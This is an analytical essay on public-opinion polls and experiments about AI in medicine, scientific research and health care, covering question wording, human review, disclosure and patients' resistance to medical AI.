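In medicine, making the question personal seems to increase unease. Only 19% expected AI to harm medical care in the country, but Yam and colleagues found 60% uncomfortable with using it for healthcare tasks such as diagnosis. The likely reason is that patients have less control, since they can't easily refuse software that a hospital has chosen. People who dislike chatbots can stop using them, so "you personally" is not very threatening in a question about AI in general. To test whether wording explains the difference, pollsters would need to change one thing at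 a time. For example, they could ask about AI in the respondent's own care with a doctor in charge, then compare the answers with those about other people's care on the same terms.

### Today's effects, promises and worries

The question in the autumn 2025 Ipsos survey, which Google paid for, was about the present. A probability sample of about 1,000 people in the United States judged what impact AI was "currently having" on ten areas, including medicine, and could answer "no impact" or "don't know".

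| Area (American respondents) | Positive | Negative | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making progress and innovating | 55% | 17% | 19% |
| Accessing information | 55% | 22% | 15% |
| Everyday tasks | 49% | 19% | 19% |
| Identifying and treating diseases | 46% | 12% | 29% |
| Work | 46% | 25% | 18% |
| Learning | 45% | 30% | 17% |
| Creating and expressing ourselves | 37% | 32% | 18% |
| Communicating | 37% | 32% | 17% |
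| Making decisions | 36% | 33% | 20% |
| Keeping information and systems secure | 28% | 32% | 26% |

Medicine led learning by one point and creative expression by nine. In Pew's survey, it led schools by 20 points and the arts by 24. The contrast is large, though the areas don't match exactly, since "the way we learn" includes an adult looking something up at home.

Medicine still stood out, with the lowest negative share of the ten areas and the highest share of people with no view. Among those who saw either a positive or a negative impact, 79% were positive about medicine, slightly more than for any other area. Many people have seen AI change how they search or study, but fewer have knowingly encountered it in a hospital. When asked about the next 20 years, people can include benefits they expect but haven't seen.

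This gives the wording explanation some of the support it lacked. Pew asked about the next 20 years for every sector, but asking about such a long period may improve people's views of AI in medicine more than in education, because much of what they hope for from medical AI is still to come. The task explanation also remains plausible, since people must have some reason to expect more from AI in medicine than in education.

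Ipsos also asked people to rate eight promises of AI from 1 (not at all promising) to 10 (extremely promising). Americans gave the medical promise, that AI "can accelerate advancements in science and medicine", an average of 6.6. Only help for people with visual, hearing and other impairments scored higher, at 6.8. AI as a learning aid scored 6.0 and as a boost to creativity 5.0.

The same people then rated eight worries in the same way. Americans were most concerned about criminals using AI (8.2) and least concerned that it could reinforce biases "in medical and other data" (7.1).

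Medicine did well whether people were rating hopes or fears, so upbeat wording is unlikely to explain its good ratings. But the medical fear they rated, biased data, is abstract, and a worry about AI missing a patient's cancer might have scored much higher.

A writer could quote the 7.1 alone to argue that Americans are worried about medical AI, or the 6.6 alone to argue the opposite. Neither number means much without the other items on its list.

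### When medicine is on one side of a choice

Forced choices can make support look stronger or weaker than it is, depending on the alternative. Ipsos asked people in 21 countries which was more important, "even if neither is exactly right": "Fostering advancements in science, medicine, and other fields through AI innovation" or "Protecting industries that may be impacted by AI through AI regulation". On average, 58% chose advancement and 41% chose protection. In the United States, the figures were 53% and 44%.

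Each answer combines an aim with a method, pairing advancement with innovation and protection with regulation. Someone who wants strict rules to keep medical AI safe for patients has no suitable answer, and neither does someone who wants to protect workers but doesn't care about industries. Medicine is also one of the most popular things that AI could advance, while "industries" is a vague word for what might need protecting. The result could have been very different if the choice had been between speeding up AI products and protecting patients.

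Published summaries lose some of this detail. Ipsos (2026) announced the result under the words "Lean towards innovation" and mentioned science but not medicine. The chart in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), keeps medicine in its labels, but its title presents the question as a choice between AI innovation and AI regulation. A reader could easily conclude that most people want less regulation, but Ipsos didn't ask whether they did. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

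The national results also suggest that the question doesn't measure enthusiasm for AI. Between 62% and 71% chose advancement in Belgium, Brazil, Germany, France, Mexico, Japan, Poland, Argentina, South Korea and Nigeria. In the other eleven countries, the share was between 46% and 54%. More people chose protection than advancement only in Ireland, South Africa and India, and by at most eight points. The table compares some of these results with the share of people in the same survey who were more excited than concerned about AI.

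| Country | Chose advancement | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 71% | 80% |
| Japan | 67% | 44% |
| France | 65% | 43% |
| United States | 53% | 33% |
| United Arab Emirates | 53% | 71% |
| South Africa | 47% | 65% |
| India | 46% | 69% |

Indians were far more excited about AI than the French but much less likely to choose advancement. Perhaps people in India had more reason to worry about their industries, or "regulation" sounds different there. Outside the United States, Ipsos drew its samples from online panels and other online sources, not from the whole population. Ipsos puts the uncertainty at about five points either way, so the order of countries within each group means little, but the gap between India and France is much too large for this uncertainty to explain.

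Americans answered the rest of the survey more negatively, so the same poll can support a positive or a negative headline. They thought, by 67% to 29%, that AI at work would eliminate jobs and hurt workers rather than create jobs and help them, and by 58% to 36%, that technology companies were introducing AI irresponsibly. Both questions were also forced choices with loaded phrases.

### A checklist for reading a poll on AI in a sector

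- Read the full question and every answer option. If there was a middle option, look at how many people chose it before comparing the result with another poll.
- Look at the unfavourable share and the "don't know" share as well as the favourable one.
- Check what the sector's name covers. "Medical advances", "medical care" and "health care" are three different subjects.
- Note whether the question is about AI now or in the future, and whether a human stays in charge.
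- Find out what people read or heard first, including definitions and earlier questions.
- In a forced choice, imagine a different alternative and ask whether the majority would hold.
- Compare sectors only within one battery, and compare years only where the pollster kept the same words.
- Check who paid for the poll and whether the pollster chose people at random.

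## Scientific research and other analytical tasks

If the task explanation is right, support for AI should depend on the job it does, even within a single sector. Some medical uses should be popular and others unpopular, and uses outside medicine should be popular when they consist mainly of analysing data. Polls support both predictions fairly well, but people also resist the use of AI for some plainly analytical work.

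### Pew's ten tasks

In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how large a role AI should play in ten tasks. They could answer a big role, a small role, no role at all or not sure.

| Task | At least a small role | A big role | No role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% | 35% | 12% |
| Searching for financial crimes, and for fraud in benefits claims | 70% each | 32% to 35% | 13% to 15% |
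| Developing new medicines | 66% | 31% | 18% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% | 23% | 22% |
| Providing mental health support | 46% | 11% | 36% |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 33% | 5% | 47% |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 27% | 4% | 60% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 19% | 3% | 66% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 11% | 3% | 73% |

Developing medicines came fourth, behind weather forecasting and the two searches for fraud and financial crime. It did about as well as other analytical work, with no visible advantage from being medical. Mental health support, also a medical task, scored 20 points lower. That gap is as large as medicine's lead over education in Pew's 2024 survey, although the figures come from different kinds of question.

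Many adults who supported "at least a small role" for AI wanted only a small one. For each of the ten tasks, no more than about a third of adults wanted AI to play a big role. Among people who wanted AI to play some role in a task, the share who wanted a big one was 47% for both weather forecasting and developing medicines, 38% for identifying suspects, 24% for mental health support and 15% for jury selection. The less support there was for using AI in a task, the more its supporters tended to want it to play only a small role.

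Jury selection is hard to classify because it involves both drawing names at random from a list, which any computer can do, and deciding whether a particular person would be a fair juror, which takes judgement. The low support suggests that many people were thinking of deciding who would be fair.

Views of the analytical tasks differed widely by education. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 85% wanted AI to help develop medicines, compared with 52% of those with a high school education or less. For weather forecasting, the figures were 88% and 62%. Even so, majorities at every level of education wanted AI to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love.

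Few people bring up science unprompted. A quarter of adults in the same survey rated AI's benefits for society as high, and Pew asked them why. Efficiency was the most common reason, at 41%. Another 23%, or about 6% of all adults, said AI would expand human and technological abilities, a category that includes faster scientific and medical progress. The true share who associate AI with science is probably higher, because Pew didn't ask people with middling views to explain them.

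### Medical research and mental health

Questions about AI's role can't show whether people expect good results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey from February and March 2026 in which 1,330 adult citizens judged how AI would affect seven areas over the next ten years. Respondents could answer that the effects would be equally good and bad.

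For "medical research and discoveries", 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. None of the other six areas reached 25% positive. For "mental health and well-being", which had the same answer options, 17% expected a positive impact and 48% a negative one. The centre asked about six more areas that summer, including education and online news, and medical research was the only one of the 13 with more positive answers than negative ones.

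The 40-point gap probably overstates how differently people view two medical uses of AI. "Discoveries" is a hopeful word, and "mental health and well-being" doesn't describe a treatment. Someone who answered "negative" may have been thinking of a lonely teenager attached to a chatbot rather than treatment. Pew's 20-point gap between developing medicines and providing mental health support is a better comparison.

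The Annenberg Public Policy Center's breakdown by group is more useful because it can show whether the order of the two items differs between groups.

| Group | Positive on medical research | Positive on mental health | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not used AI in the past month | 31% | 9% | 22 |
| Light users | 52% | 14% | 38 |
| Heavy users | 72% | 23% | 49 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 43% | 16% | 27 |
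| Aged 30 to 49 | 55% | 17% | 38 |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 63% | 16% | 47 |
| Aged 65 and over | 63% | 18% | 45 |

Every group was more hopeful about medical research. But heavy users were more than twice as likely as non-users to be hopeful about it, and they were more positive about mental health too. This counts against a strict version of the task explanation, in which people judge each use separately. People seem to have a general attitude to AI that makes them more or less positive about every use, while the task largely determines which uses they prefer.

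Using AI may make people more hopeful, or hopeful people may use it more. Non-users were also less sure, with 23% giving no view on medical research. Only 195 of them were surveyed, so their figures could be off by about nine points. Experience with AI can't explain the differences by age. In the same survey, 43% of adults under 30 were heavy users, compared with 31% of those aged 65 and over, yet the younger group was 20 points less hopeful about medical research.

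Party made almost no difference, with Democrats and Republicans within three points on medical research, depending on how the centre classified independents.

### Support for AI in science

Approval of AI in research weakens when a question brings in public money or side effects. In their October 2025 survey, Eom and colleagues found that 61% supported research involving AI and about 19% opposed it. Only 46.5% supported federal funding for such research, with 32% opposed. Industry funding fell in between, with 52% in favour. (One of the survey report's breakdown tables repeats the 46.5% under the heading for research itself, but the main table gives 61%.)

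Americans support funding science in general much more than funding AI research. According to Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical and health research, more than 90% support federal funding for basic research, even when it brings no immediate results. Part of the gap between that figure and the 46.5% who support funding AI research comes from the answer options, since 21% of the people Eom and colleagues surveyed neither agreed nor disagreed. Excluding them raises support for funding AI research to 59%, which is still more than 30 points lower.

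The phrase "research that involves artificial intelligence" may explain some of what remains. It covers both a biologist using AI to find a drug and a company trying to build a more powerful chatbot. Someone could want the government to fund only the first, so the 46.5% is a poor measure of support for using AI in science.

Eom and colleagues also asked what would follow from using AI "in science and technology". Many people expected both good and bad results.

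| Using AI in science and technology will ... | Agree |
|---|---|
| have unintended outcomes that are harmful | 69.5% |
| allow humanity to push beyond its current limits | 65.9% |
| blur the line between human and non-human | 64.4% |
| cross boundaries that should not be crossed | 59.4% |
| have unintended outcomes that are valuable | 51.7% |
| make life better for the average person | 45.4% |
| control nature in ways that humans shouldn't | 39.7% |
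| make life worse for the average person | 34.9% |

The two shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% of people expected both harmful and valuable surprises. Telling humans from machines is an unusual worry to have about a laboratory, so people were probably thinking of technology generally. Still, mentioning science did not lead most people to expect AI to improve life for the average person.

Some people may welcome AI in drug research because they trust the scientists who will use it, rather than because the work is analytical. Eom and colleagues scored people on how far they regard science as a reliable source of knowledge, think scientists should take part in public decisions, and see science as good for society. Among those with high scores, 75% supported research involving AI, compared with 50% of those with low scores. For federal funding, the figures were 62% and 32%. But trust in science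 can't explain the whole pattern, because using AI to search for financial crime has little to do with science and was at least as popular as using it in drug research.

Americans have remained hopeful about science even as their view of AI has worsened. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances but concerned that AI would take jobs. Pessimism outweighed optimism overall, and most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The headline of a YouGov poll from the same month, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), describes a similar mix of views. In that poll, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The parties disagree much more about AI's dangers than they did in the spring about its value to medical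 research.

Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports how people chose between the statement that AI has "tremendous potential to bring about advancements that will improve my life" and the statement that it presents significant risks through job loss, loss of privacy or abuse of data. In 2020, about 52% chose the potential and 33% the risks. By January 2026, 43% chose the potential and 49% the risks. Among people aged 18 to 24, 60% chose the risks.

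People may still expect advances despite that result. A person can believe both statements, and the choice shows only which one seems closer to their view. These figures could result from growing fear for jobs even if hope for science stayed the same.

Many people credit AI companies with scientific aims but suspect their other motives. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71% thought AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use for scientific and medical advances, and 78% thought they were trying to encourage its use to replace workers, so at least 49% believed both. In the same poll, 78% also thought the companies wanted to use AI to give themselves more power.

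### Experiments on the kind of task

Polls can't prove that the kind of task causes the difference in support, because tasks also differ in how familiar they are and in how much harm a mistake would do. Experiments come closer to proving it. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), the marketing researchers Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann distinguished objective tasks, which rest on measurable facts, from subjective ones, which rest on opinion or intuition. They ran four online experiments with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000.

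People trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. In one field study, researchers placed online advertisements for financial advice, which most people see as fairly objective, and for dating advice, which they don't. The advice came from either an algorithm or a person, and the researchers compared how often people clicked. Such field studies measure what people do, not just what they tell a pollster. But advertising platforms tend to show each advertisement to the users most likely to click on it, so the groups who see different versions may not be alike.

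Castelo and his colleagues also found that people became more willing to trust an algorithm with a task when the researchers presented it as more objective. This is better evidence of cause than any poll provides, because only the description of the task changed.

Pollsters will find different levels of support for AI in medicine depending on which examples they choose, because "developing new medicines" makes medicine sound like an objective task, while "providing mental health support" makes it sound subjective.

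The researchers thought that people rejected algorithms for subjective tasks partly because they wrongly assumed that algorithms lacked the necessary abilities. Before ChatGPT, they found that people used an algorithm more when it was made to seem more emotionally human. Chatbots that express sympathy are now common, but in 2025 nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted AI to have no part in religious advice. Many of them probably object for reasons that better software wouldn't remove.

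For analytical work, expected ability does seem to matter. In its 2025 survey, YouGov asked how AI would compare with professionals at various tasks in a decade.

| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 57% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| Predicting weather patterns | 48% | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| Creating software | 44% | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Predicting stock-market trends | 41% | 23% | 18% | 18% |
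| Diagnosing medical conditions | 32% | 23% | 32% | 14% |

The public was evenly divided on only one of these five tasks, diagnosis. It involves comparing symptoms and scans with known cases, which is as analytical as forecasting the weather, but people expected much less of AI in diagnosis. They may believe diagnosis takes more than analysis, as Jackson Lu's review of earlier experiments suggests.

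### Analytical tasks that people resist

Identifying suspects is a hard test of the explanation that support for AI depends on the kind of task. The work may consist of comparing data such as faces, phone records or fingerprints, but a mistake could put an innocent person in prison. People should support using AI for this as much as for weather forecasting if only the kind of task matters, but most should want it to have no role if high stakes rule it out.

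Some 61% wanted AI to play a role in identifying suspects, 13 points fewer than for weather forecasting. Nearly all of that difference came from the share wanting AI to play a big role, which was 12 points lower. High stakes seem to make people want a smaller role for AI, though most still want it to have some role. The question is vague, however, so one person may imagine software that searches security footage for a detective to check, while another may imagine a computer that decides whom to arrest.

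The same result shows that a sector's rating is a poor guide to opinion on the tasks within it. In Pew's 2024 survey, 19% of adults expected AI to have a good effect on criminal justice, but a majority later accepted its use in one of the main jobs of the police. People asked about the whole sector may have been thinking of sentencing or parole.

CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) lists taxes among the jobs that Americans were less comfortable giving to AI, together with medical diagnoses, personal finances and driving taxis. Taxes are on this list even though tax returns consist of arithmetic and rules, and hardly anyone values the human contact. People were more comfortable giving AI impersonal or boring jobs, such as proofreading and searching online. Views differed only slightly by age. YouGov carried out the poll in March 2026 with 2,500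 adults.

CBS News suggests that people are wary of AI where it would affect them more directly and the consequences might be greater. This fits their wariness about using AI for tax returns, since the person who files a return pays for the errors. It may also explain why using AI to search for benefit fraud is popular. A false accusation can do great harm, but most people don't expect to be accused.

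People don't always accept AI in tasks that are remote from their own lives. Pew asked about AI advising "people" about their faith, not the respondent, and found more opposition than for any other task. CBS News also found scepticism about AI analysing military and intelligence data, a task that is both analytical and remote from most people's lives. The likely objection there is the scale of the harm a mistake could cause.

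The CBS News poll gives more evidence that people have a general attitude to AI. People who didn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were more likely to oppose its use for military analysis. The tasks themselves have little in common, so these people were probably reacting to AI itself, or to relying on it when a lot is at stake.

Part of the contrast between CBS News and Pew may come from their questions. Pew let people choose a small role for AI, which leaves room for a human to check the work, while CBS News asked about AI doing a job instead of a person. Someone might be glad to have software check their tax return but refuse to let it file the return alone. Leaving the decision to a person doesn't always make opinion favourable, however. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April 2026 survey of 1,082 adult citizens, found that opinion of AI offering investment advice was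 slightly favourable (39% favourable, 34% unfavourable), but opinion of AI offering personalised legal advice was unfavourable (27% favourable, 45% unfavourable), although the customer makes the final decision in both cases.

The type of task therefore only partly explains public support for AI. People are most supportive of using it for analytical work when a mistake would do little harm, or when someone is likely to catch the mistake before it does harm. Mistakes in drug development are especially likely to be caught, because years of laboratory work and clinical trials separate a computer's suggestion from a patient's prescription. A diagnosis, by contrast, can lead to treatment the same day, and the doctor who reads it may be the only check.

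## Health care, from scheduling to diagnosis

Most Americans would let AI do some of the work in their own health care, usually with a person checking it, but few would leave a diagnosis or an insurance claim to AI alone. Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults from its random panel about this in June 2026. The results test the task explanation within a single sector and show how much support remains when people are asked about their own treatment.

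### Eight tasks, with and without human review

For each of eight tasks, Pew asked whether people were open to AI doing it on its own, were open to AI doing it if a human did a final review, or wanted AI to have no part in it. Pew's 2025 question was less precise because people who chose "a small role" had to guess who would make the final decision.

Translation was the most popular use of AI. Yam and colleagues found that 78% of respondents were open to AI translating for a patient, including 52% who wanted a human to review the result and 26% who would let AI do it alone. Another 12% wanted no AI at all. Insurance claims were the least popular use, with 46% wanting no AI and 5% willing to let AI decide alone.

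In the same survey, Pew asked half the sample whether a health care provider should tell patients when AI does certain tasks. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) published the answers in August in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*. The table shows these answers beside those on AI's role.

| Task | Openness to AI | Want to be told |
|---|---|---|
| Translating for a patient | 26% AI alone, 52% with human review, 12% no AI | not asked |
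| Scheduling appointments | A solid majority open, alone or with review | 56% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 86% of upper-income and 59% of lower-income adults open | 64% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | Generally open | 72% |
| Explaining lab results | About half or more open with human review | 80% |
| Analysing medical scans | About half or more open with human review | 81% |
| Making a diagnosis | Few open to AI alone | 81% |
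| Deciding insurance claims | 5% AI alone, 46% no AI | not asked |

People are more open to AI doing clerical work than to AI deciding what happens to a patient. *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools* (Heath, 2026) lists note-taking among the administrative tasks that patients accept, even though the software has to listen to the whole appointment.

Like tax returns, insurance claims don't fit the task explanation well, because checking a claim against a policy's terms is analytical work. A likely reason for the opposition is distrust of the company using the AI. According to Fingerlakes1.com's *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care* (2026), a regional news site's account of the Pew survey, at least half of adults had little or no confidence in how insurers, AI companies and the government would handle AI in health care. Adults were more divided about doctors,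 with 26% highly confident in them, 34% somewhat confident and 25% with little or no confidence. Someone who expects an insurer to use AI to refuse claims may object even if the software reads policies well.

A smaller poll also suggests that stakes matter as much as the kind of task. In May 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 people which tasks they would trust only to a human provider and not to an AI agent (*Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, 2026).

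| Task | Would trust only a human |
|---|---|
| Changing a patient's medicines | 62.9% |
| Responding to worries about medicines | 57.5% |
| Giving emotional support | 54.8% |
| Judging whether a medicine is needed | 53.3% |
| Making sense of lab results, medication details or health records | 50.9% |
| Advising on diet | 31.8% |

In Verasight's poll, adjusting medicines was the task people most often reserved for a human, eight points ahead of emotional support, although much of that work consists of applying rules about doses and test results. This suggests that people's objections to AI were not mainly about losing human contact. A wrong dose can do serious harm, while dietary advice, which people were least inclined to reserve for a human, rarely does. Verasight's figures are not comparable with Pew's because Verasight made people choose between a human and an AI. Someone who chose a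 human for lab results could have accepted AI with human review in Pew's poll.

### Comfort with AI in one's own care

Pew also asked how people would feel if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments. Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable, 30% said they would be comfortable and 10% were not sure. In December 2022, when Pew asked about a provider relying on AI, 60% said they would be uncomfortable and 39% said they would be comfortable.

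A change in the answer options could account for the whole of the apparent nine-point drop in comfort. In 2026 Pew offered a "not sure" option, and 10% chose it. The two shares from 2022 add up to 99%, which leaves no room for that answer.

It doesn't explain why the uncomfortable share stayed the same. If the unsure group had come proportionally from both sides, discomfort would have fallen to about 54%. Either most unsure people had called themselves comfortable when they had to choose, or some people became uncomfortable between the two surveys. Among those who took a side, the uncomfortable share rose from 61% to 67%, but this comparison assumes that unsure people would have split the same way as everyone else.

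Pasquini (2026), in the report's *Appendix*, breaks the 2026 answers down by group.

| Group | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 36% | 54% |
| Women | 24% | 65% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 23% | 68% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 29% | 60% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 34% | 55% |
| Aged 65 and over | 34% | 57% |
| College graduates | 34% | 59% |
| Postgraduates | 41% | 53% |

In all of these groups, including postgraduates, more people were uncomfortable than comfortable. Adults under 30 were the most uneasy, though they are not the least familiar with AI. Comfort varied more by income than by age or gender. According to Fingerlakes1.com, 43% of upper-income adults were comfortable, compared with 22% of lower-income adults.

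The income gap also appears in tasks that don't require medical judgment. Upper-income adults were 27 points more open to AI handling prescription refills, and Yam and colleagues found that people with higher incomes and more education were more open to AI in all eight tasks. So the gap can't come only from different views about whether AI can diagnose an illness. People with good access to doctors may imagine AI as an addition to their care, while people with poor access may expect to get it in place of a doctor. Pew didn't ask about this, and general trust in institutions could also explain the gap.

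A promise of human review seems to make people much more comfortable. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which over half of American adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them. Pew found only 30% comfortable, even though its question, taken literally, gave AI a smaller role, as a tool the doctor used. The obvious difference is that Gallup guaranteed the clinician a veto, while Pew left people to imagine how far the doctor would defer to the software. Only a split-sample experiment could show how much of the gap comes from that guarantee.

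Even when people are asked about their own care, their answers depend on the task. In Pew's 2022 survey, as IT-Online reported, Americans were wary of AI for surgery, for recommending pain treatment and for mental health support, and 59% would not want AI-driven robots for surgery. They were more open to AI screening for skin cancer. These differences give some support to the task explanation, but they are not evidence about medicine's lead over other sectors, which would require asking the same personal question about those sectors.

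### What people expect to gain and lose

People may dislike AI in their treatment because they doubt its medical ability or because they expect to lose something else. Answers to Pew's questions on the wider effects of AI in health care point to the second reason. The public was almost evenly split on whether AI would improve patients' health, but more people expected it to harm than to help privacy and patients' relationships with their providers.

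| Expected effect of AI on ... | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Access to care | 31% | 20% |
| Costs | 19% | 26% |
| Relationships between patients and providers | 10% | 47% |
| Privacy of health information | 8% | 51% |

Nearly five times as many people expected AI to worsen relationships with doctors and other providers as expected it to improve them. For privacy, the ratio was more than six to one. Access to care was the only one of the four areas that more people expected to improve than to get worse, and even there about half of adults expected no change or had no view. For the five effects where Pew reported uncertainty, 22% to 32% of people weren't sure.

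These answers may help explain why people are more hopeful about medical care in general than about their own. A person may believe both that AI will find more tumours and that it will leave their doctor looking at a screen, and a question about their own doctor is more likely to make them think of the screen.

The technology alone doesn't explain the worry about relationships between patients and doctors. Note-taking software could free a doctor to look at the patient, yet only a tenth of adults expected relationships to improve. Perhaps people assume that hospitals will fill the time saved with more appointments. They may also remember electronic health records, which many doctors complain have kept them typing. Pew's results don't include people's reasons, so they don't support either explanation.

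### Being told, and having a say

Many patients don't know whether AI is used in their care, and they can't object to a use they don't know about. When Pew asked adults whether a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care, 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% weren't sure. Uncertainty was about as common among postgraduates (48%) as among people with no more than a high school education (46%). Of those who said yes, 22%, or fewer than 4% of all adults, thought they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it.

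Most people therefore have an opinion of AI at the doctor's without ever having knowingly encountered it there. This supports the first premise of the wording explanation, that many people have no settled view and judge whatever example comes to mind. It is also a reason to expect their answers to change once they have some experience of it, though it doesn't show in which direction.

Support for disclosure is much clearer. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 72% thought it was extremely or very important that a provider tell patients about using AI in their care (44% extremely and 27% very, with the difference due to rounding). Only 7% thought it was not too important or not at all important.

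People wanted to be told even about uses of AI they accept. More than half wanted to be told if AI schedules their appointment, and 33% did not, the largest such share for any of the six tasks. For diagnoses and scans, 81% wanted to be told and 10% did not. Wanting to be told is a poor measure of opposition, because respondents gave up nothing by saying yes and Pew didn't mention any drawback, such as having another form to sign at every visit.

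Many people want control as well as information. About half (53%) thought they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, and 17% thought they had quite a bit or a great deal. Asked to choose between two statements, 63% said they would like more say and 21% were comfortable with how much they had. Among White adults, 60% felt they had little or no say, compared with 40% to 43% of Hispanic, Asian and Black adults.

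### If the AI were proven more accurate

Doubts about accuracy can't be the only reason people want a human involved. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked people whether they would prefer to rely on an AI tool, a human or both to read medical scans if the AI had been proven more accurate than a human. Of those asked, 81% chose both, 14% only the human and 3% only the AI.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said the scan result reflects the lack of trust in AI found throughout the poll, in which 76% thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. But respondents could want both readings without distrusting AI. A tool can be more accurate than a doctor on average and still miss things that a doctor would catch, so two readings may be better than one. Quinnipiac attached no cost to the second reading, so choosing both is sensible.

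Whether using both would be better depends on what happens when the doctor and the AI disagree. A doctor who always defers to the AI adds nothing, while one who often overrules a more accurate tool will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Quinnipiac didn't say who would decide, and respondents probably assumed the doctor would. A harder question would have been whether people prefer a quick result from the AI or a two-week wait for a human to confirm it.

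The same figures can be read as acceptance. Together, the 3% and the 81% make 84% who would want AI to help read their scans if it were proven more accurate, and only one in seven would refuse its help. Quinnipiac's 2025 and 2026 polls on AI in general found nothing close to that level of support. The word "proven" matters because Pew's question about comfort gave respondents no such assurance.

### Why patients resist

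The marketing researchers Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offer the best-known explanation of patients' reluctance in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argue that people see themselves as unique but think machines treat everyone alike, so patients fear that AI will overlook what is unusual about their case. The researchers call this concern uniqueness neglect.

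In the first of eleven studies, researchers offered business students a free assessment of their stress levels. Some students read that a doctor would make the diagnosis, and others that a computer would. Both groups read that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of earlier cases. About 40% signed up for the doctor and about 26% for the computer. Since the stated accuracy was the same, a belief that computers make more mistakes does not obviously explain the gap, though some students may not have believed the figure.

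Other studies in the series looked for the cause and found that people who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted AI more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised. It also disappeared in two conditions relevant to the polls: when the patient was somebody else, and when the AI supported a human provider's decision instead of replacing it.

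The first of these conditions may help explain why questions about impact and questions about comfort get such different answers. When people are asked about the impact on the whole country, nearly all the patients are other people, so a fear of being neglected themselves would hardly affect their answers. The second condition matches the wish for human review that Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac all found.

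In a 2020 commentary titled *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider, provided the AI is better than the human*, Mark Pezzo and Jason Beckstead disputed how strong the resistance is. They argued that in the studies where people compared two providers of different accuracy, people tended to choose the more accurate one, even if it was the AI. Longoni and her colleagues replied that automation is one drawback that people weigh against others, so a sufficiently accurate AI can overcome it. On that reading, the two sides disagree mainly about how much automation counts against an AI. Quinnipiac's poll can't settle that, because people could avoid the trade-off by choosing both.

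Later experiments have confirmed the reluctance more clearly than the proposed cause. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde gave 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only its supposed source. People who believed the advice came from AI, either alone or working with a doctor, thought it less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it. The result for joint advice conflicts with the 2019 finding that resistance disappears when AI only assists. One reason may be that Reis and his colleagues compared joint advice with advice from a doctor alone, so any AI involvement could look like a loss.

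Seventy-two percent of Americans think it is highly important to tell patients about AI, but if the label alone makes people less willing to follow good advice, telling them could lead some to ignore it. Their result suggests that how a doctor explains the AI's part in a decision will matter. It isn't a good argument for secrecy, since patients who found out later might trust their doctors less.

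People may instead be reluctant to use medical AI because they feel they don't understand it. Romain Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021) that people feel they understand how a doctor reaches a decision better than how an algorithm does. Much of this feeling is an illusion, and it weakens when people have to explain the doctor's reasoning. Short explanations of how the algorithm works made people more willing to use it. If a lack of understanding drives the reluctance, explaining the AI should help even when its care is no more personal.

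The uniqueness account also doesn't easily explain why some people see a benefit in being treated like everyone else. In Pew's 2022 survey, some people expected AI to reduce bias and unfair treatment in health care. According to IT-Online, their main reason was that AI would make systematic judgements "without being influenced by a patient's characteristics". That may appeal to a patient whose doctors have dismissed her pain because of her race or sex. Whether people mind a machine ignoring who they are probably depends on how doctors have treated them.

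### Using chatbots for health

Most Americans are uneasy about their doctor using AI, but 34% of adults use chatbots themselves for at least one of eight health-related reasons, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). The table shows how common each reason was among chatbot users. About half of adults use chatbots, so halving a figure gives roughly the share of all adults.

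| Reason for using a chatbot | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|
| To get health information quickly | 55% |
| To work out what is causing symptoms | 50% |
| To get information about treatments | 44% |
| To get health information at little or no cost | 43% |
| To learn more about a provider's diagnosis | 42% |
| To help understand lab results | 39% |
| To get information they are uncomfortable talking about | 35% |
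| To help decide whether to see a provider | 29% |

A quarter of American adults use a chatbot to investigate their symptoms, a task close to the diagnosis that few would leave to AI alone. Among people who use chatbots for health, 47% found the information very or extremely helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not too helpful or not at all helpful. These ratings leave out anyone who tried a chatbot for health, found it useless and stopped. They also don't measure accuracy, since a clear and reassuring answer can seem helpful and still be wrong.

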